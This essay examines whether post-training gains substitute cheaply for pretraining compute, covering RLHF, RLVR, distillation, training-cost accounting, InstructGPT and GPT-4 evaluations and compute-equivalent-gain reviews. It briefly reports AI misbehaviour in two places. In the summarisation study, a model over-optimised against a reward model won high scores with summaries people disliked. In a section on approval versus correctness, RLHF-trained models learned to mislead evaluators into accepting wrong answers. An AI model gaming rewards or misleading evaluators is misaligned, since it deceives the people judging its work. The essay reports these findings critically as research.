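# How cheap post-training gains change the economics of frontier AI development

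## Pretraining, post-training and how their costs are counted

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers train the network on a very large body of text. Post-training is everything they do to the model afterwards to make it useful.

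In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small post-trained model to those of an untuned model more than a hundred times larger. Later researchers claimed more broadly that post-training can match large increases in pretraining at a small fraction of the cost. If they are right, this affects what laboratories should spend money on, how well a developer with a modest budget can keep up with the leaders, and whether laws that use training compute to identify dangerous models identify the right ones.

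### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the network predicts the next token of a text, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for 0.5. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these errors over text the model has not seen, and lower is better.

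Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If someone types a request for a soup recipe, the model may produce the recipe or three more requests for recipes, because web pages contain both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this problem to the training objective, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

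The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on examples of the desired answers. For example, a contractor might write a good thank-you note in response to the request "thank my neighbour for feeding the cat", and the model trains on the pair. SFT uses the same arithmetic as pretraining and differs only in the text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing a model's answers. For example, a person reads two wedding toasts drafted by the model and marks the better one. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to thousands of such choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. They usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because optimizing too hard for the score produces answers that score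 well only because of the reward model's mistakes.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check on the model's output. For example, if the model is asked what each of seven friends owes when they split an £84 restaurant bill equally, it earns a reward only if it answers £12. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3* and applied it to mathematics and to instructions where a program can check that the model followed them. Developers also use it for software, rewarding the model when its code passes tests.

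Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. For example, a large model might answer fifty thousand questions about tax forms, and a small model then trains on the answers. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher scores every token, whereas RLVR gives one score for the whole answer. Each token's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. If the teacher gives a token probability 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the score is about +0.69, and training makes the token more likely.

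### How the recipe changed

The 2022 recipe for InstructGPT had three stages and used little data. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. They then fitted a reward model to rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. By 2024, the open recipe of *Tülu 3* used around a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Tülu 3's RLVR stage was still small, at about 10,000 prompts.

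DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in January 2025, made reinforcement learning, rather than SFT, the main part of post-training. DeepSeek first fine-tuned its base model on more than 100,000 samples of worked reasoning, then ran RLVR until scores stopped improving. It used the resulting model to generate about 800,000 examples for another round of SFT, and finished with a mixed round of reinforcement learning.

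In 2026 many laboratories split post-training among specialist models. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) contains the first full description of this method. After a general round of SFT, Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of the model on search, coding, mathematics and other domains, then merged their skills into one student model by on-policy distillation. It did this to avoid a see-saw effect, in which training on one skill made others worse. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) adds the organisational reason that separate teams can train specialists in parallel.

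Xiaomi's results mostly support the method. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the student rose from 89.3 to 94.1 per cent, compared with 93.9 for the best specialist. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it rose from 67.8 to 73.4, just under its teacher's 74.2. But Xiaomi's own table contradicts its claim that the student keeps the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, the student scored 45.4 and the best teacher 51.7, and the student's creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

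Other developers have taken the idea further. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists combined into one model, and Lambert counts nine for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. Not every developer follows this practice. Microsoft consolidated MAI-Thinking-1's three specialist runs by ordinary SFT on their outputs.

### Counting training compute

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. A short rule gives a good estimate:

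training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) shows where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as many operations, adding four more per parameter.

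GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists 3.14 × 10^23 because it uses the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters. It also expresses this total as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

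Training compute is usually estimated at six FLOP per parameter per training token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so the estimate should count only the parameters active for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the figure for GPT-3. Counting all 671 billion parameters would overstate the compute eighteenfold.

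The other adjustment is for reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate its answers before it can train on them. Generating takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a token that the model also trains on takes about eight in total. Tokens in discarded attempts still take about two, though the model learns nothing from them. Chips also run further below their peak speed when generating text than when training on it, so a FLOP of reinforcement learning tends to cost more money than a FLOP of pretraining.

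### Four costs that are easy to confuse

The price quoted for a model is usually the cost of the final training run, which produced the released version. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the best-known example, 2.788 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, an extension to longer documents took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, or 0.2 per cent of the total.

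That last number makes post-training look cheaper than it was. During post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from a model in its R1 series, but the table covers only V3's official training and so excludes the cost of producing the teacher. The same problem arises with the specialist models of 2026, since a developer could count the cost of a dozen unreleased teachers as part of the final run or as something else.

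*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model of 32 billion parameters, gives a fuller account of one run. On a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, pretraining took about 47 days and post-training about 9, at a total cost of $2.75 million. Much of the post-training time went to running SFT at four learning rates in parallel and then pausing to evaluate the results, because theory gives little guidance on the right settings. After the release, the team continued the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. This extension took roughly 113,000 GPU-hours, more than twenty times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training.

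DeepSeek's report explicitly excludes the cost of the experiments that precede the final run. These include small trial runs, failed ideas, synthetic data and models that nobody releases. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, notes that people in the field often call the trials "derisking runs". *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), also from Epoch AI, estimates that final runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in research computing in 2024. Its estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. Three companies are a small sample, and the error bars are wide. Still, the gap between the cost of a run and the cost of the research behind it is large enough to matter here, because a follower who learns from others what works can skip much of the research.

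Data and human labour are a third cost, and in post-training they can cost far more than computing. According to an appendix to *Balancing the Budget* (2025), fine-tuning a small model on 10,000 examples takes about an hour of GPU time, which rents for $1.75. The same appendix quotes 50 cents to a dollar per example for human annotation, so labelling those examples would cost $5,000 to $10,000. Synthetic data has lowered this cost. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts the labour for a human preference dataset at $60,000 or more, and a synthetic preference pair at one to two cents.

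Pretraining data also has a labour cost, though developers rarely pay it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that, for each of 64 models, paying people for the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training computation. This imputed cost appears in no laboratory's accounts. Pretraining looks as cheap as it does partly because its text was free.

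The fourth cost is inference compute, the computing that a finished model uses to answer. It comes to about two FLOP per active parameter per token, so GPT-3 would use as much compute as its whole training run after processing 900 billion tokens, or 900 million answers of a thousand tokens each. Because inference compute grows with the length of the answer, a model that post-training has taught to reason for ten thousand tokens before it replies uses ten times as much on every question as one that replies in a thousand.

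### The claim in three parts

"Post-training is a cheap substitute for scale" runs together three statements, and any of them could be true while another is false.

One claim is that post-training yields gains as large as those from a big increase in pretraining. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. If a post-trained model matches one that had ten times the pretraining compute, the CEG is 10. The evidence includes tests in which people choose between two models' answers and reviews that convert benchmark improvements into pretraining compute. Results of both kinds depend heavily on the task, since a technique can greatly improve performance in mathematics without improving recall of facts.

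The claim about price is that a post-training gain costs far less than the pretraining it replaces. The main evidence is published training budgets and experiments by small teams. The comparison is misleading when it sets the cost of a single post-training run, without its failed trials, teacher model or annotators, against the full cost of developing a larger base model. A small team's result also leaves out the cost of developing the base model it started from.

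The remaining statement is that the advantage persists at the frontier, where base models are already strong and the leading laboratories are post-training as hard as they can. The relevant evidence is how gains grow as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, how much frontier models that share a base differ in ability, and which developers have caught up. Lambert (2026) gives some reason for doubt in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, arguing that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for developers without large resources, much as pretraining had by early 2023. If so, the 2022 result could be correct but a poor guide to current post-training costs.

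Whether cheap post-training works at the frontier matters for compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. These thresholds depend on the assumption that a model's ability roughly follows the compute counted. If cheap post-training works only on models well behind the leaders, the most capable models will still be above the threshold, but if it also works at the frontier, a developer could match those models while staying below it.

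## Human preference tests: a small tuned model against a large untuned one

Early evidence that a little post-training could outweigh a lot of pretraining came from tests that asked people which of two answers they preferred. OpenAI ran the best-known of these tests on InstructGPT in 2022. Two years earlier, it had tried the same method only on summarising Reddit posts.

### A first test on summaries

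In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Contractors then compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the summarisers against it by reinforcement learning. To test the models, they asked people to choose between a model's summary and the Reddit user's own. People chose the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summary 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that was given only supervised fine-tuning.

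In one respect this is stronger evidence than the InstructGPT result, because the large model had also been trained on summaries, so unfamiliarity with the task doesn't explain why it lost. However, some of the advantage came from the longer summaries written by models trained on human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters to length. After correcting for it, they found that people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model's summaries to the human ones about 65 per cent of the time.

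The method was expensive for its day. Reinforcement learning on the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, and labelling took thousands of hours. Because of the expense, the team never ran the important control of supervised fine-tuning on high-quality demonstrations produced with the same labelling effort. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from the benefit of careful human data.

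In the same paper, harder optimization against an early version of the reward model first produced summaries that people liked more, then ones they liked less. Eventually the reward model gave its highest scores to summaries that people disliked. More compute at this stage won't keep improving the summaries unless the reward model improves too.

### How OpenAI trained and tested InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to the tasks OpenAI's customers requested. Most of their prompts came from the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying its models. The team removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user, and tested the models on prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Nearly half the prompts asked for open-ended writing, such as a short story about a bear who makes friends with a seal. More than 96 per cent of the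 data was in English.

The 40 or so labellers were contractors from Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers. To train the reward model, the labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. This used their time efficiently, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so the reward model learned a fair amount of individual taste.

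The reward model gives each answer a score, r. Training fits the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts which answer a labeller will choose:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of two points to 88 per cent. In the last stage, reinforcement learning maximizes the score minus the penalty for drift:

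r − 0.02 × ln(probability of the answer now / its probability under the SFT model)

If training has made an answer a thousand times more probable, the penalty is 0.02 × ln(1,000), or about 0.14 points. A modest gain in reward can therefore outweigh the penalty for a large change in the model.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The main chart in the InstructGPT paper scores each model by how often labellers preferred its answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning. By this measure, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored higher than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In a direct comparison at 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, plus or minus 3 points.

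GPT-3 did better with a few-shot prompt, a prefix containing examples of instructions and good responses. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prefix. Labellers preferred the large InstructGPT to this prompted version 71 per cent of the time (plus or minus 4 points), and they still preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model to it as well. Converted roughly to the scale of the reward-model formula, the large model's lead fell from 1.7 points (an 85 per cent win rate against GPT-3 without the prefix) to 0.9, so two hours of prompt-writing closed about half the gap. GPT-3 must already have been capable of much of what labellers liked in InstructGPT, and post-training made that behaviour the default.

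The preference for InstructGPT held up when OpenAI checked two likely sources of bias. The test prompts came from people using early InstructGPT models, so they suited InstructGPT's style, but the results barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The labellers who judged the answers had also produced the training data, but a separate group who had produced none of it preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

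The kind of data mattered more than the amount. OpenAI also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent of the time, even though labellers had written or ranked answers to fewer than 50,000 prompts for InstructGPT's training. The FLAN and T0 models did about as well as GPT-3 did when given a good prompt.

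### Two ratios that are easy to run together

For the 175-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute and reinforcement learning took 60. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so post-training added 1.8 per cent to the original training compute. This is far below the threshold in European Union guidance, which treats a developer who modifies a model as the provider of a new one when the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute.

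GPT-3 has about 135 times as many parameters as the smallest InstructGPT. Both base models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute should differ by about the same factor. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3 and 27.5 for the smaller base model, a ratio of 132.

The 1.8 per cent figure is for the compute OpenAI used to tune the large model, but the small model won the surprising comparison, so the figure doesn't show that 2 per cent more compute can replace a hundredfold increase in size. Tuning the large model took 64.9 petaflop/s-days, more than twice the compute used to pretrain the small one. The small model must have needed much less tuning compute than that, since it has far fewer parameters to run and update. Even if it had needed the same amount, the small InstructGPT would have taken about 92 petaflop/s-days in all,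 around a fortieth of what GPT-3 needed. Either way, tuning the small model saves compute, provided that the developer's goal is a model labellers prefer.

Compute figures leave out the labellers' pay. Ouyang and colleagues write that data collection and all training runs, including experimental ones, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they don't say how much the labour cost. At the annotation rates quoted in *Balancing the Budget*, 50 cents to a dollar per example, the 13,000 demonstrations and 33,000 rankings would have cost between $23,000 and $46,000. The true figure was probably higher, because writing an answer or ranking nine of them takes longer than attaching a label.

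### What the small model could not do

The small InstructGPT did not match GPT-3 on standard tests, which suggests that it had not really caught up. The table uses results from Ouyang and colleagues to compare the small model, before and after post-training, with the untuned 175-billion-parameter model. The prompts for all three models included worked examples, and higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
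|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense), % | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to), % | 58.7 | 64.4 | 79.8 |
| RTE (whether a passage supports a claim), % | 58.5 | 54.5 | 61.4 |
| SST (positive or negative review), % | 84.2 | 83.8 | 94.4 |
| QuAC (a series of questions on a text), F1 | 36.0 | 39.4 | 45.4 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension), F1 | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
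| DROP (reading with arithmetic), F1 | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| French to English translation, BLEU | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

(F1 and BLEU measure how closely the model's words overlap with a reference answer.)

The small InstructGPT lost to the large GPT-3 on all eight tests. Post-training raised the small model's score on three and lowered it on five. Even on QuAC, where post-training helped most, it closed only about a third of the gap to the large model. The compute-equivalent gain therefore depends on how it is measured. It is more than 130 by labellers' preferences and barely above 1 by HellaSwag scores.

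Post-training also made the large model worse at some tasks. With reinforcement learning alone, its few-shot score fell from 69.8 to 52.0 on SQuAD v2 and from 39.9 to 26.6 on translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". They reduced the losses by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. At each step, they combined an update from the reward with one from ordinary next-token prediction. This brought SQuAD v2 back to 69.9 and translation to 36.8, with little change in labellers' preferences. Strengthening the penalty for drift instead did not work, even at a hundred times its usual strength.

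The remedy recovered less of the lost performance when the models had to answer without worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5 in this setting and InstructGPT with the remedy scored 15.2, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the losses as minimal.

The pretraining data mixed in to preserve the model's existing abilities also seems to have accounted for most of the compute. The team used eight pretraining examples for each of 256,000 reinforcement learning episodes. If every example filled the model's window of about 2,000 tokens, that comes to some 4 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, processing them would take around 50 of the 60 petaflop/s-days, leaving only about 10 for training the model to produce answers labellers preferred.

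### GPT-4's exams before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a more direct test of whether RLHF adds capability. OpenAI gave GPT-4's base model and its RLHF version the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, which ranged from university entrance tests to a sommelier's theory paper. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the RLHF version 74.0.

Scores on individual exams changed much more. Chemistry rose from 58.3 to 71.7 per cent, and microeconomics fell from 90.0 to 76.7. Overall, 13 scores rose and 15 fell. Much of this change is probably noise because the exams are short; the chemistry gain was only eight questions out of 60.

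The design of this test favours the base model, which is useful here because it reduces the tuned model's advantage in following instructions. Each prompt began with worked answers to similar questions, so the base model didn't need post-training to understand the format. OpenAI left out essays and other free responses because its way of collecting them probably helped a model that follows instructions. Under these conditions, RLHF had almost no effect on the average score. The result applies to RLHF as OpenAI practised it in early 2023. It doesn't settle how much RLVR can add, since RLVR rewards correct answers rather than approval.

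RLHF did improve GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The base model was only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and the post-trained model was much better. But RLHF also made GPT-4's confidence in its answers less accurate. Before post-training, the probability it gave to an answer roughly matched the chance that the answer was right, and afterwards the match was considerably poorer.

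The same report shows that win rate can be a poor measure of capability. People preferred GPT-4's responses to those of GPT-3.5 on 70.2 per cent of 5,214 user prompts. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of candidates and GPT-4 in the top tenth. People preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 more often, 85 per cent of the time, although the two shared a base model and InstructGPT's scores were similar or lower on many benchmarks. The prompts and raters differed, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the size of a win rate evidently doesn't have to reflect the size of the difference in ability.

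### When approval and correctness part

RLHF trains a model to win approval, which it can do by being right more often or by being more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) separates the two by having people judge answers whose correctness the researchers could check. After RLHF, human approval rose by 14.3 points on programming tasks and by 6.0 or 9.4 points on question answering, depending on the reward model, but correctness barely increased in any case. Evaluators also confidently accepted wrong answers more often.

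The problem seems to be the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. When the researchers used a reward closer to what they wanted, correctness improved, and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. A preference test can't distinguish a model that has become more correct from one that has become better at misleading people, because the scores come from the people being misled.

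Post-training's effect on truthfulness varies across studies. The large InstructGPT and GPT-4 both improved on TruthfulQA, but *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that accuracy on the multiple-choice version fell by an average of 25 per cent, mostly because of SFT. The results probably differ because the studies used different models and data. RLHF pushes a model towards whatever its labellers rewarded, which only sometimes includes truthfulness.

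### What customers pay for

A defender of the 2022 result can reply that benchmarks are the wrong test. Customers pay for usable behaviour, and even a knowledgeable model is a poor product if it responds to a request by generating more requests. Ouyang and colleagues support this argument with data on their own customers' prompts. About 57 per cent were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18 per cent were for classification and question answering, the main tasks in academic benchmarks. InstructGPT also did better in ways a business would notice. On tasks that required using only a text in the prompt, such as summarising, it made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

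This is a good reply when it comes to the economics of a product. In 2022, a company that wanted a better writing assistant should have tried RLHF before pretraining a model a hundred times larger. The paper itself concludes that spending on alignment was then more cost-effective than spending on size, at least for the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers made.

That qualification matters more when the work is harder to check. Someone who asks for a story can tell whether they like it, which is most of what they wanted, but someone who asks for a program needs it to run and may approve of one that fails. That second buyer, like a regulator who wants to know whether a model can help design a weapon, cares about what the model can do, and the small InstructGPT still had the capabilities of a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

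## Reviews that convert improvements into pretraining compute

Post-training greatly improved InstructGPT's outputs in labellers' judgment but barely improved its scores on some benchmarks. One model can't show which result is typical, so *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects published results on more than a dozen techniques and converts each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain.

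### How the conversion works

Take a model with pretraining compute C1 and some enhancement, and find the pretraining compute C2 at which a model without the enhancement gets the same score. Then:

CEG = C2 / C1

Suppose the plain models in one family score 40 per cent on a benchmark after 10^22 FLOP of pretraining, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. A developer fine-tunes the 10^22 FLOP model, and its score rises to 47 per cent. A plain model would need 10^22.7 FLOP, or about 5 × 10^22, to reach the same score. C1 is 10^22, so the CEG is about 5.

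Ideally the two models belong to the same family, and the developer has trained both compute-optimally, with the model size and amount of text that give the best result for the compute. Published papers rarely include enough models to draw the whole curve. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they usually looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one and used the ratio of their training compute as a lower bound on the CEG. Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Training it took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3, but it beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. Its CEG on those tests is therefore more than 20.

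### What the 2023 review found

The review sorts techniques into five categories:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something outside itself, such as a web browser.
- Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives.
- Scaffolding enhancements put the model inside a program that splits up a task, stores notes and calls the model repeatedly.
- Solution-choice enhancements generate several answers and pick one.
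- Data enhancements produce better examples for fine-tuning.

The table lists some of the estimates. The one-time cost is the compute used for any extra training, as a share of pretraining compute. The inference cost is the compute used to answer, as a multiple of what the plain model uses.

| Technique | Does it involve training? | CEG | One-time cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Yes | More than 20 in maths and factual knowledge, none in translation | 0.1% | 1 |
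| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations (Orca) | Yes | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on coding puzzles the model wrote and solved | Yes | More than 22 in coding | 0.04% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | Yes | More than 67 in hard maths, about 5 on easier tests | 10% | 1 |
| Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | Yes, to make the second model | More than 26 on maths word problems | 0.05% | 200 |
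| Few-shot prompting with worked examples | No | More than 26 on SuperGLUE (language understanding), about 2 on some other tests | 0 | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought: asking for step-by-step reasoning | No | About 9 on maths word problems | 0 | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | No, scaffolding only | More than 10 in coding | 0 | 80 |

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute.

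The review counts anything that improves a finished model, including a better prompt, so these results cover more than post-training in the ordinary sense. Only the techniques that involve training are direct evidence that post-training is cheap. These techniques still look good on their own, and most add nothing to the cost of an answer. The prompting and scaffolding techniques need no training, but they make each answer several times more expensive, or about 80 times in the case of LATS.

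The estimates of the compute each improvement requires are rough too. The review puts InstructGPT's reinforcement learning at about 0.2 per cent of pretraining compute, but OpenAI's figures give 1.6 per cent, probably because the review's estimate excludes the pretraining text mixed into that stage. The estimates also leave out labour. One method of training a verifier, in which people mark every step of a solution, used about 0.001 per cent of pretraining compute and had a CEG of about 8 in mathematics. But it needed 800,000 human labels, which would take 1,100 hours to produce even at five seconds each.

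### Where the ratio breaks down

The result depends heavily on the benchmark. Toolformer's CEG is more than 20 in mathematics, about 7 in question answering and 1 in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Adding a searchable text database to a model gave a CEG of 43 in predicting Wikipedia text, between 8 and 17 on general web text, and almost no gain on two other datasets. Lifland, Becker and Campos point out in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* that the Wikipedia text closely resembled text in the training corpus.

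Researchers also tend to publish results from the benchmarks on which their technique did best, and Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest CEG they could find for each benchmark. Both practices raise the estimates, while reporting lower bounds reduces them. It therefore isn't clear whether the review's estimates are too high overall, but the largest ones are the least reliable.

One reason is that the ratio becomes very large when extra pretraining hardly helps. If each tenfold increase in compute in the invented example added 2 points instead of 10, the same 7-point improvement would be worth three and a half tenfold increases, a CEG of about 3,200, even though the fine-tuned model would be no better than before. If larger models score lower than smaller ones, the ratio is meaningless. This happened on AQuA, a set of mathematical questions, where a model of 175 billion parameters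 did worse than one of 52 billion. The formula gave chain of thought a CEG of 0.05 there, as if it were harmful, although it raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

Extrapolation makes the problem worse. On MATH, a benchmark of hard problems, the smallest Minerva model beat a plain model with 67 times its compute, which supports a CEG of more than 67. To get an exact figure, Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to scores against the logarithm of compute and extended it. This gave 1,700 for the fine-tuning alone and 1.2 million when Minerva also generated many answers and chose the most common. No developer has trained the models that these figures imply, and the review describes some of them as implausibly high. Its figure of more than 3,900 for InstructGPT has a similar weakness. That figure is the product of 30 for supervised fine-tuning and 130 for RLHF, but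 the largest plain GPT-3 had only about 130 times the compute of the smallest.

A poorly trained comparison model also inflates the result. The original CEG estimate of about 9 for chain of thought came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. The review's second calculation, using a newer family of models, gave a CEG between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks. Some of that drop is due to the choice of tasks, because the newer tests involved less mathematics.

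Multiplying the CEGs of different techniques can also overstate their combined gain. If two techniques have CEGs of 10 and 5 but mostly correct the same mistakes, using both will give much less than 50. Lifland and colleagues guessed at the overlap by raising each smaller gain to a power below one. With their preferred setting, 10 and 5 combine to 10 × 5^0.6, or about 26. Applied to the techniques published since 2020, this setting implied that the total gain available for a fixed model was growing tenfold a year. Other settings they considered defensible gave fourfold to fortyfold, and they cautioned against taking the number too seriously. In the one case where they could compare the separate and combined gains of two agent methods, the gains multiplied almost exactly, though they had very little data for those estimates.

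There must also be a limit to what post-training can achieve. Lifland and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which no amount of post-training would plausibly make as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They recommend that researchers forecast raw scores instead of CEG, because a high CEG may mean either that a technique is good or that pretraining has stopped helping. That seems right for long-range forecasts, but CEG is still a reasonable rough measure for comparing two models of similar size on one benchmark.

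### Later evidence on the same question

The 2023 review is now mainly of historical interest. Most of its results come from GPT-3, PaLM and other models of that period, and developers have since trained models to do by default some of what the review treated as optional, such as reasoning step by step. Later studies make more consistent comparisons and support a narrower version of its conclusion.

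METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, kept the base model fixed and tested versions of GPT-4 with the same simple scaffolding on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or building a web page. The base model succeeded on 5 per cent of tasks and the June 2023 release on 30 per cent. This gain from OpenAI's post-training was about as large as the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. If GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute as its predecessor, as Davidson and colleagues assumed, that suggests a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of very roughly 10.

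METR then tried to improve the agent further with better tools and prompts, and with a reward model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant. This suggests that OpenAI had already made most of the easy gains, although METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through the company's public service. The first gain may also be overstated, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model.

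A much larger comparison, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), shows where post-training helps. It used results from about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate, for each amount of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2 per cent of post-trained models exceed. Base models were already close to this score on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but were far below it on hard mathematics problems and tests of following instructions.

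Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the attainable score at a given amount of compute changed as newer models came out between mid-2024 and early 2025. It was fairly stable on four of six benchmarks and improved most clearly in mathematics. Some of that improvement may come from better pretraining data, which the study could not rule out because it observed existing models rather than running controlled experiments. The best scores still rose consistently with pretraining compute, which suggests that post-training cannot freely replace pretraining.

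### The gain from reasoning training

In late 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same gain in benchmark scores. They fitted an S-shaped curve to benchmark scores against pretraining compute for one family of models. They then found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute of the model's non-reasoning counterpart. This ratio, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), was about 9 for OpenAI's o1 compared with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

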